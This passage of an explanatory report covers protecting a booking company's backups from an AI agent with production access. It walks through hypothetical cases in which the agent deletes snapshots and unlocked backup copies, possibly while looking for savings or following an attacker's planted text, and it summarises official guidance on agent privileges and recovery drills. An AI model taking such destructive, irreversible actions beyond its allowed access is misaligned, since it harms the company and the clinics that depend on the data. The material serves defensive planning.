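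**The agent can enter the backup account, and the copies there aren't locked.** The agent deletes them as easily as it deleted the snapshots. Only the disks survive, so the company loses 19 days and eight hours of data. Reading the disk might also take 2.8 hours, but reconstructing nearly three weeks of bookings from clinics' emails would take much longer. If the agent had acted just before the employee wrote the next disk on July 1, the company would have lost 30 days.

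Either the lock or the separate login would have been enough to protect the company's recent copies from plain deletion. An agent that couldn't enter the backup account could not have deleted even the unlocked copies, and the lock prevented deletion when the agent did get in.

**The copy job has been off for 31 days.** The agent still can't enter the backup account, and the lock is back in place. But the copy job was turned off after it ran on May 20, perhaps by the agent while looking for savings. The lock on that last copy ended on June 19, and the rule deleted the copy. When the agent wipes production the next day, the backup account is empty. The company again loses 19 days and eight hours, although nobody broke or bypassed any protection.

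The loss could be even greater if the employee made the monthly disk from the backup account instead of from production. Both backups would then depend on the same nightly job, even if a diagram showed them as independent. On June 1 the newest copy in the backup account was already 12 days old, so the disk would hold the bookings as they stood on May 20, and the company would lose 31 days and eight hours of data.

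A simple alarm on the age of the newest locked copy would prevent this. In normal use that copy is never more than about 26 hours and 47 minutes old, so the company can set the alarm to go off at 28 hours. It would have gone off at 6 a.m. on May 21, a month before the deletion. The alarm has to run in the backup account, because one in production could be switched off along with the backup job. It also has to measure the age of the copies themselves, because an alarm that reports failed jobs might not react to a job that never starts.

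### What a ransomware-only review would conclude

Suppose a reviewer examines the same four versions but assumes that any attacker starts on the receptionist's laptop. That attacker would need an administrator's login for production, then another for the backup account, which requires a second factor. The reviewer also reads the backup plan, which says a copy goes to the backup account every night.

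| Version | Newest surviving copy | Data lost | Ransomware-only answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | Locked copy, June 20 | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Agent can enter the backup account | Locked copy, June 20, if someone saves the key | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Agent can enter, and there is no lock | Disk, June 1 | 19 days 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Copy job off for 31 days | Disk, June 1 | 19 days 8 hours | 8 hours |

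A reviewer who considers only ransomware always gives the same answer, because they assume that the backup account's login keeps the attacker out and that the copy job is running. The answer is right for the design as given. It is also right when the agent can log in to the backup account, but the reviewer's reasoning is wrong, because the lock protected the data and the login did not.

A ransomware review based on the British NCSC's principles would check that backups refuse destructive requests and that alerts go out when backups stop, so it would probably catch both the missing lock and the stopped job. It might still miss the developer's open session, which would look harmless to a reviewer thinking about outside attackers.

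### Trying the calls on copies nobody needs

The review on paper can be wrong, because permissions often work differently from how people remember them. To check it, the company can make a small database of invented appointments, say 10 GB, with the same settings as the real one, and let the nightly jobs take a snapshot and copy it to the backup account. An employee then tries each call in the table on these disposable copies, using the agent's credentials on the machine where the agent runs, because testing from the employee's laptop would test the employee's access instead.

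The employee should send the calls directly instead of asking the agent to try them. If the agent declines to delete a backup, the company learns something about the model but still doesn't know whether the storage would have accepted the request. Sending the calls directly is also safer. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026 by the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, advises developers to test their controls with both people and AI systems. But it limits the use of AI systems as test attackers to cases where straying outside the test couldn't harm critical systems. A production account full of patients' appointments doesn't meet that condition.

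The main danger is that a mistyped identifier could destroy real data or backups. Each call should name one disposable copy exactly, with no wildcards, and a colleague should check the identifier against a written list before the employee sends the call. The company should also restore a recent backup of the real data before the test starts.

The test copy should go under the same lock as the real copies, because a separate test area might have different settings. Nobody will be able to remove the copy for 30 days, but storing 10 GB for a month costs little. For each call, the employee records the response AWS returned, whether an alarm went off and whether the data could still be restored. The response alone isn't enough, since S3 can return a success code for a deletion when it has only hidden the file.

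Some calls are too broad to test this way. Deleting staff logins or changing a retention setting for the whole account would affect real data, so the company should test them in an empty account with the same rules. Some cloud requests also offer a dry run, which reports whether the caller has permission without carrying out the request. A dry run may not show whether a lock would have blocked the request.

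The results are valid only for the permissions the agent had on the day of the test. The company should repeat the review whenever it gives the agent a new task or connects another account, and it could rerun the calls from a script every month. The script would not cover a new open session unless somebody also repeated the search for credentials.

### Practicing the restore

The estimate of 2.8 hours covers only the copying, and it assumes a speed that nobody has measured. Robinson, Noonan and colleagues argue in the Google chapter *Disaster Planning* that failure is almost unavoidable in the long term and that organizations should keep working on their ability to recover. AWS's *Step 10. Incorporate backup in your incident response plan* recommends including backups in incident exercises, starting with basic ones and working toward a full, complex one.

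In a basic exercise, the booking company might restore a single table and compare it with the live one. In the full exercise, staff should assume that production is gone, its administrators' logins don't work and nobody may use the agent. They would restore the newest locked copy to a new account, because restoring it to production would give the agent access to the data again. They would then connect the booking software to the restored copy and check for a known appointment from the previous evening.

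Suppose they take 40 minutes to find the device that generates codes for the root login. The copy then runs at 60 MB a second instead of 200, so it takes 9.3 hours, and connecting the software takes another hour. The clinics would be without their booking system for nearly 11 hours, about four times as long as the estimate. A test on a quiet Sunday would reveal this while the company can still buy faster storage or move the device.

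Veeam's *Data Trust and Resilience Report 2026* suggests that many companies are more confident about recovery than they should be. Veeam, which sells backup software, surveyed more than 900 senior IT, security and risk leaders. Of these, 90% were very or extremely confident that they could recover within their recovery time objective, the longest they plan to be without a system, but only 69% said those objectives fully matched what the business needed to keep operating.

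Among organizations where ransomware had affected data or operations, 28% recovered all the affected data and 44% recovered less than three quarters of it. According to Channel Post MEA's *Veeam Reveals a Growing Gap Between Cyber Resilience Confidence and Actual Recovery*, they recovered an average of 72%.

The gap between 90% and 28% is less striking than it looks because the two figures cover different groups and different questions. The 90% describes confidence in recovery speed among all the organizations surveyed. The 28% describes how much data was recovered by ransomware victims only, who may have had weaker defenses to begin with. Fewer than a third of the organizations had suffered any disruptive cyber incident in the past year, so the recovery figures probably come from fewer than 300 of them. A drill would be a fair test because each company predicts its own recovery and then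 measures an actual restore.

ITWeb reports that Veeam attributes incomplete recovery partly to processes that companies assume will work and never test. That is plausible, and Veeam lists tested recovery among four practices of organizations that recover well. But its survey summary gives no recovery rate for companies that run drills, so we can't tell how much the drills helped. Of the organizations that had increased their security budget, 40% recovered everything, compared with 16% of the others. Veeam describes this as a correlation.

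### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance on agents' privileges is more useful at the start of this procedure than at the end. The main document, the May guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA, the NSA and three other agencies, covers in detail how to limit an agent's access but never mentions backups.

Several of its recommendations would still have helped the booking company. It advises organizations to classify an agent's actions by likely impact and reversibility, and to require human approval before an agent deletes critical records. System designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. It also says that requests to delete logs should wait for human review. Its conclusion recommends putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

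The guidance comes closest to discussing backups in its advice on reversibility. But a company can't tell whether deleting a database is reversible until it knows which copies would survive, and the guidance doesn't explain how to find out. It recommends being able to roll a system back to "known-good agent behaviours", which would restore the agent but not the appointments. A company could follow all of this advice and still keep every copy of the database in one account.

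The October document from NIST, NSA and CISA goes a little further, listing "clean recovery baselines" and drills of recovery plans among the normal preparations for an incident. It also tells organizations to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, which is a good reason to count the credentials an agent could reach as well as the ones it was given. The document is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, though it says some practices may also suit companies that use them.

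Its definition of an incident is too narrow for a backup review. A "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, so the term doesn't normally cover an agent following an attacker's planted text, even though the booking company would lose the same snapshots. But the document's near-miss category is useful. If AWS refuses an agent's attempt to delete a locked copy, the company should investigate that as carefully as a loss, because the lock may be the only protection still working.

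NIST is still preparing its more specific guidance for agents. It plans to adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. In October it renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after an executive order directed US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In a separate paper from February, NIST (2026) asked for comments on how to identify, authorize and audit agents.

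Guidance on outside attackers doesn't always cover backups either. On November 30, 2026, CISA warned about criminals who use AI agents to automate break-ins. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) recommends least privilege, separate networks and rehearsed response plans, but doesn't mention backups.

The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security center makes the clearest official request for recovery rehearsals in its July 2026 guidance on outside attackers, *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks*. It tells organizations to rehearse with up-to-date backups that they have already tested and that nobody can read, change or delete without authorization. That is good advice for the booking company too, but its backups also have to withstand deletion by an agent that is authorized.
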